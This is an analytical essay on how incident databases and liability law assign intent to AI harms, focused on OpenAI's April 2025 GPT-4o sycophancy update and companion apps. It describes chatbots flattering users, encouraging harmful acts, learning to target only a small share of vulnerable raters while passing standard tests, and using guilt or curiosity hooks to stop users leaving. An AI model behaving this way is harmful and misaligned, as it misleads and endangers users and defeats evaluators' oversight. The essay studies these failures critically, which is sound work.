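# How incident databases and liability law assign intent when an AI harm comes from both design choices and unplanned model behaviour

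## When a designer's choice and an unplanned behaviour cause the same harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, editors of incident databases may group the event with similar ones, often recording whether it was intentional. Courts may have to decide who is liable, which can depend on what the maker knew or wanted. Both tasks are fairly easy when a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam emails. They are harder in a mixed case, where the harm results from both a company's deliberate decision about its product and a tendency the trained model developed that nobody had specified.

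In an invented example, a company trains its chatbot on user ratings, so the kinds of reply that earn a thumbs-up become more common. After some months, the model endorses nearly anything people tell it. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or of their interests. A man writes that he feels well and plans to stop taking his heart medication. The chatbot congratulates him on trusting his body. He stops taking it, and a week later he is in hospital.

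Whether anyone intended what happened has a different answer for the reward, the flattery and the injury. The company intended the reward, because a team chose it in the hope that people would like the product. Nobody wrote the flattery into a specification, but an engineer may well have seen it coming, so whether it was intended depends on who knew what. Nobody at the company wanted the injury, and perhaps nobody imagined it.

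*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which something close to this happened. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the users wanted to do things like take drugs or steal, and they gave good ratings to replies that backed them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before. The simulation is crude (the vulnerable users came with descriptions implying that they were gullible),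 so it reveals little about how often real people would be harmed. But it shows that rewarding approval can be enough to produce the behaviour without anyone wanting it.

### Four relations to a harm

A decision-maker can aim at a harm, foresee it, disregard the risk of it, or fail to foresee it. These four relations, listed from most to least blameworthy, roughly match the mental states in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes. The template has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it, according to H2O's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*, a page from an open legal casebook. *The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice* (2022), for instance, uses the same four terms. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* presents these terms as a replacement for older words, such as "maliciously", that had no fixed meaning.

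| Relation to the harm | Term in the Code | State of mind about the result | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed at | Purposely | Wants to cause it | A boy throws a stone at a window to break it |
| Foreseen | Knowingly | Is practically certain of causing it | A builder cuts through the roots of a neighbour's tree to lay a pipe, knowing that the tree will die |
| Disregarded | Recklessly | Knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | A driver reads messages at high speed, aware that this causes crashes |
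| Unforeseen | Negligently, if the person should have seen the risk | Does not think of it | A tenant leaves a heavy flowerpot on a windy ledge without a thought for the pavement below |

"Foreseen" and "unforeseen" don't match the Code's categories exactly. "Foreseen" is stricter in the Code than in ordinary speech, because knowledge of a result requires practical certainty. Someone who thinks a harm fairly likely and goes ahead anyway is therefore reckless. "Unforeseen" covers more than negligence, because it includes harms from risks that no reasonable person would have thought of, and the Code attaches no blame to those.

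LawShelf, a legal education site, uses an example to distinguish purpose from knowledge. Wilma puts a bomb on a plane to kill two of the passengers, Fred and Betty, and all one hundred people on board die. She killed Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. The Code defines "intentionally" to mean purposely, so under its definition only two of the hundred killings were intentional. Few people would use the word that way in conversation, which suggests that the meaning of a one-word entry for intent can depend heavily on the definition used.

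For the chatbot, the more useful feature of the Code is that it judges conduct and result separately. A person can act on purpose while being reckless, or merely careless, about what the act causes. The driver reads the messages on purpose but does not mean to hit anyone. Similarly, the company meant to reward approval, but that does not establish whether it intended the hospital stay or was reckless or careless about it. Much of the disagreement over mixed cases comes from confusing intent to make a choice with intent to cause its result.

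The Code has a rule for combining the two. Where the seriousness of an offence depends on the mental state, the offence takes the lowest grade that the evidence supports for any material element. Deliberate conduct with a reckless result therefore counts as a reckless offence. This is a default rule, meaning one that fixes the answer when the evidence on intent is missing or mixed. It assigns mixed cases the less serious mental state, but a database could just as well adopt a default that assigns the more serious one.

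Scale makes it harder to tell knowledge from recklessness. A company with a hundred million users may be practically certain that its chatbot will hurt somebody, while thinking it very unlikely to hurt any particular person. Under the Model Penal Code's definition, it is not clear whether this counts as knowledge. Taken literally, the definition might cover every carmaker, since carmakers know that some of their customers will die on the road. Recklessness seems to fit better, because its definition allows that some risks are justified.

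### What developers choose and what they get

A design choice is a decision by the people who build or release a product, such as what to reward a model for or which features to ship. An emergent behaviour is a tendency that a model develops through training or use without anyone specifying it. For ordinary software, the line between a choice and an accident is fairly clear, because either a programmer wrote the instruction or the program has a bug.

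Trained models blur the line between design choices and unplanned behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares making a model to growing a plant. The grower picks the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise set the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, and the model's inner mechanisms form out of these. Developers also choose the tests that a model must pass before release, but for the most part they do not choose its individual replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flattering. In its account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the set of reward signals and their relative weights as shaping the behaviour that training produces.

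Emergent behaviour can be predictable even if nobody specified it, as sycophancy seems to have been. But some emergent behaviour is a surprise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, notes that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its replies. Training then pushes the model towards replies with higher reward, with a strength $\beta$. For a gentle push, the change in the share of agreeing replies is roughly

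$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user. With made-up values of 0.3 for $p$, 0.2 for $\beta$ and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises by about two percentage points. If the starting model almost never agrees with the error, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little for training to amplify. Otherwise the direction depends on the reward gap, and the gap comes from the people whose ratings taught the reward model what to favour.

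Before training, a developer can measure how a reward model scores agreeing with a user's mistake compared with correcting it. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement earned more on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. The mathematics assumes idealised training, and commercial reward models may differ from public ones. Still, the sycophancy here follows from reward scores that a developer can inspect, though checking only whether the reward favours the truth on most questions would have missed the problem.

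Two papers argue that unplanned behaviour can be foreseeable, which matters for liability. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for their users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure that results from rewarding affirmation. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if an invented legal citation can be calculated from a model's architecture and input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk.

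Proving that a company foresaw a risk is harder than proving that the risk was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker would have thought of it. Published warnings readily support a claim that the company should have known. Showing that it did know, and went ahead, takes evidence about the people who made the decision, such as a memo or a test result. The date of the design choice also matters. Researchers had measured sycophancy in language models by 2022. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A company that started rewarding its models for winning approval before any of this work could plausibly say it did not foresee the harm, but a company making the same choice today would have much more difficulty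 saying so.

### How a database records an incident

An incident database collects reports of harm so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to a harm.

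To code an incident is to assign it to the categories of a taxonomy by written rules. The coder, a person or now sometimes a language model, reads the reports and records which system was involved, what kind of harm occurred, who suffered it, and whether it was intentional. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held more than 750 incidents and two independent taxonomies by 2024. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms, and notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

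The coder of the heart-medication case would probably have only a news story about the man and some screenshots. The evidence for choosing between "foreseen" and "unforeseen" is in the company's internal records of design changes, safeguards and approvals, which are the sort of records Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have. Without them, the coder has to guess or use a default rule.

### The vocabulary of liability

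Courts can compel companies to hand over such records, and some forms of liability depend less on them. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, so courts assess it by looking at conduct. Under strict liability, a seller is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a legal textbook chapter, reprints the classic American formulation, which applies strict liability even to a seller who took "all possible care".

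A product has a design defect when the fault lies in its plan and so is present in every unit, though courts differ on how to test for one. Failure to warn means the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* illustrates both with software that reads MRI scans. If the software is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't disclose this, a misdiagnosed patient could claim failure to warn (and negligence). If the software changes with experience and gets much worse at spotting some abnormalities, a claim could allege a design defect, even though nobody designed the deterioration.

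Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that this body of law is attractive for AI cases because it focuses more on defects in the product than on the developer's often opaque practices. State of mind still matters somewhat, because the influential 1998 summary of the law that CALI also reprints defines a design defect by foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided. For the flattering chatbot, a lawyer could propose as the alternative design a correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The company could answer that the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and that some of the fixes Williams and colleagues tried backfired and taught the model subtler manipulation.

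### What depends on the label

A label for intent steers prevention. *TASRA* (2023)

*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorts risks by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were deliberate, because the answers affect which policies might work. If coders file the chatbot case as intentional, it is grouped with scams and cyberattacks, and the natural response is misuse controls such as blocking bad actors, but this case has no bad actor to block. If they file it as unintentional, the natural response is more testing before release, which might help, although the standard tests in the experiment by Williams and colleagues mostly missed the problem. Neither label identifies the reward, which is what the company could most directly change. *TASRA* adds a caution that also applies here: when people build several systems with different objectives, there may be no well-defined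 "creator's intent".

The way a database labels mixed cases also affects its statistics. The AI Incident Database lists public policy researchers among its users, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes finding new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. If 30 of 100 incidents were plain misuse, 40 were plain accidents and 30 were mixed, the share recorded as intentional would be 30% if mixed cases were labelled "unintentional" by default and 60% if they were labelled "intentional".

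The intent label can affect how much money a court awards. The man with the heart condition could in principle recover his medical costs under strict liability without proving what the company knew. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, generally require something worse than carelessness. If an engineer had warned by email that the new reward would make the chatbot agree with sick people, the harm could be classed as disregarded rather than unforeseen. That could raise the sum a jury may award, even though the reward, the flattery and the injury would be the same.

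## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

The invented heart-medication case closely resembles a real one. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and by Friday all users had it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. People complained almost at once that it had become absurdly flattering. It called users geniuses, and when someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it praised the idea's potential. It also did more worrying things. According to OpenAI, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update.

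OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, says little about the cause except that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May, covers the training, the tests and the decision to release. Because OpenAI was describing its own mistake in both, its excuses deserve more suspicion than its admissions.

### What OpenAI changed in training

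Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates meant to change the model's personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, the company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

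The April update bundled several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially believed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw some cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

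Later reporting mostly supports this account. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the investigation. The feedback buttons may not have been the only source of data on what users liked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on the users' choices.

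Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Without that experiment, OpenAI can only make an informed guess about how much the signal contributed, and outsiders can't check the guess because they don't have the data or the weights OpenAI gave to each reward.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before release. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning users would pass them. Some expert testers, who chat with each model to get a feel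 for it, thought this one was slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. In its Model Spec, OpenAI had already instructed the model to avoid sycophancy, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of the launch process. Anthropic, a rival company, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

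The A/B test was mostly not an independent check on the training. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning this kind of approval. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, however it earns them, so a good result was weak evidence that the reward was a good one. The expert testers were a more independent check, because their job was to assess the model against the Model Spec and their own judgement.

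OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between positive metrics and the subjective doubts of a few testers. It relied on the metrics, and later said that was wrong. Expert testers may have doubts about many launches that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often they do. If testers reported a vague feeling that something was off before every release, that feeling would be weak grounds for stopping one.

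### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so than the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company called the April update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, which includes GG. The company did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's account of 2 May describes the restored version simply as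 having more balanced responses. That is probably true compared with HH, but it leaves out that GG was still sycophantic.

### Warnings and usage figures inside the company

The New York Times reported details about usage that bear directly on intent. OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the paper that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it each day.

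This makes the case one of engagement optimisation, which means building or tuning a product to increase how long, how often or how willingly people use it. However, the evidence for this concerns the choice between finished models. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts or the newspaper's report shows that return visits were part of the training reward. That reward counted approval, while the selection between models counted both approval and return visits. Approval and return visits don't always go together, since people sometimes go back to things they wouldn't give a thumbs-up.

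The other addition is that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing of this update. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy by name on Slack but passed on only a general unease about tone when it was time to decide. A court could order OpenAI to produce the messages. Until one does, the employees' account has the advantage of being somewhat more detailed, and OpenAI's has the advantage of being on the record.

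There were also earlier warnings. In 2020, OpenAI staff argued about Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology and to which many users had become attached. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the newspaper that some harm to users from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This probably falls short of the Model Penal Code's stricter definition of knowledge, because Krueger was describing a risk and not a practical certainty. But her account makes it hard to argue that no one at OpenAI had considered the risk.

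The court filings claim more than the reporting supports. Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, filed for a man who spent 63 days in psychiatric care, alleges that OpenAI deliberately adjusted its reward model to favour user satisfaction, and that it designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic knowing that some users would develop psychosis. OpenAI's account largely supports the first allegation, since adding the thumbs signal was plainly deliberate. It doesn't establish the second, which concerns what the company wanted the signal to do and what it knew about the result. Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* similarly alleges that heightened sycophancy was one of several features OpenAI designed to create psychological dependency. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, which counts against this allegation, although a company can reward behaviour that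 its published guidelines discourage.

Some of the filings' evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger is weaker than it sounds. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites a safety researcher's remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" as evidence that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. Jan Leike made that remark after leaving the company in May 2024, and he was criticizing its priorities in general and didn't mention flattery. The Irwin complaint attributes to OpenAI a finding that people trust sycophantic models more and prefer to use them again, but the words it quotes come from the abstract of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who are academic researchers, published that paper in October 2025, so the quotation can't show what OpenAI knew in April.

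The dates also matter for deciding which harms to attribute to the update. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update was released. Irwin sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in two days in late May, according to the complaint, about three weeks after the rollback. If sycophancy contributed to either case, it came mostly from other versions. The update is the best-documented part of a longer problem, and an incident report that covers only those few days in April would miss both cases.

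### How a reward for approval becomes flattery

A model can learn to flatter users without anyone instructing it to. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The model's replies vary a little by chance, so some are franker and some are kinder. If users click thumbs-up slightly more often on the kinder ones, the reward signal comes to score them higher, and training makes them more common. The next round of training then starts with a model that is already kinder. Because the model learns a general tendency to praise, it can also praise a user's plan to stop taking medication.

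The other rewards normally push back. Say that a primary reward scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user-feedback reward gets a share $w$ of the total weight and the primary reward gets the rest, flattery's advantage over frankness is

$$(1-w)(0.6-0.8) + w(0.9-0.5) = 0.6w - 0.2$$

Raising the weight on user feedback from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the advantage from −0.08 to +0.04, so training makes the model more flattering instead of franker. The sign changes at a weight of one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real system has more than two signals, but the example shows how the company could reverse the direction of training by adding a signal that looked useful, without changing how the primary reward scores answers. The advantage is the same reward gap that, according to Shapira and colleagues, determines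 whether training amplifies sycophancy.

Choosing between finished models can add to the effect of training on user approval. If engineers produce several versions and release the one that users like best, they favour the version that flatters most effectively, even if none of them intended to build a flattering model. In April 2025, OpenAI trained on user approval and then also used it to choose which version to release.

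### What experiments say about people's ratings

The explanation depends on people preferring to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using data that companies use for training. The data contained about 15,000 pairs of replies for which people had marked the one they preferred. The researchers had a language model label the replies for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, so they were not simply rewarding flattery.

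They also examined the model that scored replies during the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, this model scored a reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections did much better when they included a helpful explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher almost half the time. So how much a reward favours flattery depends a good deal on the reply it is compared with, and a curt correction is at a disadvantage whether or not it is true.

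Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings to test the next step, how ratings affect behaviour. Their most relevant result for GPT-4o is that the chatbot could learn to behave badly towards only the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. An A/B test reports averages over all users, so it could easily miss such a harm, and might even count the 2% as satisfied. HH flattered people so openly that ordinary users noticed within a day, but a subtler version might have stayed in use for much longer.

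Cheng and colleagues later ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. This is more troubling than the ratings data alone, because the approval and the harm occurred in the same people. However, Shapira and colleagues found in 2026 that rewards favoured agreement on only a minority of questions, so training on human preferences doesn't always produce sycophancy.

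OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use, starting in the autumn of 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more. But a company that judges its updates by how often people return will count these heavy users as successes, so it needs another measure to find out how they are doing.

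### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The GPT-4o case is unusual because OpenAI explained part of what it did. For most products, outsiders see only the behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies chatbots that make an emotional appeal just as the user tries to leave, which looks very much as though someone designed it.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell, such as a remark that it was time to log off. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of them read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, including guilt about leaving too soon, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint.

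| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app the researchers added for contrast, would lower it to about 31%. The "real farewells" mentioned in the abstract came from simulated users talking to real apps, according to the study's method section. How often human users get such a reply also depends on how often they say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, one with Flourish and two with chatbots outside the audit, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

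To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received, at random, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The ratio for messages (about 16 to 1) is very large largely because the baseline is tiny, and a minute and a half is not a long time. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was much the same whether the conversation had lasted 5 minutes or 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

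Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. A usage metric would count all of the continued conversations as engagement, even though people restated that they wanted to leave in about three quarters of the 250 that the researchers read.

In a final experiment, participants read one of the farewells and rated how they would react. The clingy and coercive messages made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message did neither, although it had been by far the best at keeping people in the chat. A company that watched for complaints would therefore be unlikely to notice its most effective tactic.

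The study can't determine whether anybody designed these replies, and it partly acknowledges this. Much of its wording implies strategy. It says that the apps "deploy" tactics, and that the absence of manipulation in Flourish supports the idea that design intent shapes behaviour. But at the end it lists model optimisation, instructions from developers and side effects of fine-tuning as possible origins, and leaves open whether the designers even know about the replies. The comparison with Flourish can't isolate the effect of intent, because Flourish is a single app that differs from the others in purpose and business model, and perhaps in its underlying language model too. In apps that host characters, users are another possible source of the behaviour. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, and a boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wrote him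 that way.

The mix of tactics is weak evidence that the companies did not carefully tune their apps to prevent exits. The curiosity hook works best and annoys people least, so careful tuning would probably have made it the most common tactic. It made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while guilt about leaving early made up 34%. This looks more like a language model imitating needy characters from fiction than the result of systematic testing, though a company could also have designed its app badly. Better evidence would come from the apps' hidden instructions, or from comparing the same model before and after training on engagement.

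The two readers agreed almost perfectly about which replies were manipulative. They could judge this from the wording alone, but the wording contained no information about who put it there.

### What a warning changes

The study put the app makers on notice when it came out in August 2025. A company that hadn't known how its chatbot answered a goodbye could find out by reading the paper. If it then left the behaviour in place, the resulting harm would be hard to call unforeseen, even if the company had changed no code. A company's relation to a harm depends on what it knows when it makes each decision, and leaving a product unchanged counts as a decision.

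A warning's legal weight depends on what it says and who hears it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which they felt understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into the emails. They were warnings of a sort, but their senders were mostly thrilled, and nothing in them pointed to a reward signal. A tester's feeling that HH was off is more closely tied to the release decision, but it is vague. A Slack channel about sycophancy in HH would be specific, and if the people who approved the release had read it, there would be a fairly strong case that they disregarded the risk. Recklessness in the Model Penal Code also requires that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable, so OpenAI could still argue that nobody had reason to expect anything worse than annoying replies.

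That argument is weaker for the period after the public complaints. OpenAI acted on HH within three days, which suggests it was not indifferent to the problem. It then relied on GG, which had a milder version of the same fault, and kept GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, a less validating model. During those months the company built tests for sycophancy and worked on protecting vulnerable users, and it had growing reason to think that some of them were being harmed. The newspaper eventually found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths, though it did not link them to particular versions of the model.

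The table lists the main decisions. The entries under "aimed at" are OpenAI's goals. They do not include harm, because nothing in OpenAI's accounts or the reporting suggests that it wanted anyone hurt. "Foreseen" means foreseen as a practical certainty.

| Stage and date | Decision | Aimed at | Foreseen | Disregarded | Unforeseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release, by April 2025 | Add a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and data | Replies that users like | No evidence of a harm that staff thought practically certain | Arguably the general risk of sycophancy, which staff had discussed but no launch test measured | That the changes together would weaken the reward restraining sycophancy |
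| Before release, April 2025 | Favour HH after A/B tests | Satisfied users who return often | No evidence, as above | No clear evidence at this step | That flattery might explain the good results |
| After internal warnings, 24–25 April 2025 | Release HH despite testers' doubts | A more capable model with a better personality | No evidence that anyone was practically certain of harm | Disputed: sycophancy by name, if the employees are right; only a vague unease about tone, if OpenAI is | How strong the flattery would be in wide use, and any serious injury |
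| After public complaints, 27–29 April 2025 | Change the system prompt and restore GG | Less flattery, without losing the March gains in mathematics, science and coding | Some remaining flattery, since Altman said that more than one update had the problem | Possibly the risk that GG posed to vulnerable users | How serious the effects on some users would be |
| After public complaints, May–August 2025 | Keep GPT-4o as the default while developing tests and safeguards | A working product during the repairs | Some remaining flattery | Arguably the risk to users in fragile states, more clearly so as reports came in | How many people were affected, at least until the company began looking for signs of distress |

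## The MIT causal taxonomy: entity, intent and timing

An incident database can't record as much detail as that table. A coder using the MIT causal taxonomy would have to reduce the GPT-4o episode to three entries: who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release.

The taxonomy is part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of risks compiled from other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the taxonomy, and its 2025 revision covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents. A journal article with the same title (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extended the repository to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each entry is a risk as a paper describes it, often in a single sentence, rather than an actual event. The AI Incident Database now also uses the taxonomy's fields for real incidents,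 with quite different results.

Coders choose exactly one level in each field. The definitions below follow the 2026 article, and the two most important are direct quotations.

| Field | Level | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| Entity | Other | The risk arises from interaction between humans and AI, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
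| Intent | Intentional | "the risk occurs due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | "the risk occurs due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | The source does not make clear whether the risk is intentional |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
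| Timing | Other | The risk spans both stages, or the source gives no clear time |

The word "expected" makes this a broad definition of intent. Wilma, who bombed a plane to kill two of its hundred passengers, expected everyone on board to die, so she committed a hundred intentional killings under the MIT definition but only two under the Model Penal Code. The MIT definition counts harms as intentional if the decision-maker aimed at them or foresaw them, and counts unforeseen harms as unintentional.

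The taxonomy has no clear place for disregarded harms. The driver who reads messages at the wheel doesn't expect a crash on that trip, so a crash would be unintentional. But a company that takes an equally small risk with each of its many users can expect to hurt somebody, which would make the harm intentional. Scale causes the same problem under the Model Penal Code.

The goal in the definition belongs to whichever entity caused the risk, and that entity can be an AI system. In the 2025 version, 34% of the coded risks were intentional. About 23 of those percentage points were risks that papers attributed to people, and at least 8 were risks they attributed to AI systems. So someone who filters the repository for intentional risks to study human wrongdoing will find that roughly a quarter of the results are about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

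### From eight pathways to three fields

Slattery and colleagues adapted their causal taxonomy from a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and often cited. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous into eight cells by timing (before or after deployment) and cause. The four causes are deliberate action ("on purpose"), a side effect of poor design ("by mistake"), the surroundings (such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory), and changes that the system makes to itself ("independently").

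One of Yampolskiy's examples of a mistake before deployment is "disproportionate weights in the fitness function", the score that training is designed to maximise. OpenAI's teams reached a very similar conclusion about the April update, in which they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But somebody at OpenAI chose those weights deliberately, and deliberate action belongs in a different category. Yampolskiy writes that most of the problems he lists would fit several categories, and that he put each one where it was most likely to occur. This mattered little for his purposes, because his main argument was that people who build malevolent AI on purpose are the most important danger, and a rough line between deliberate harm and mistakes is enough to make that point.

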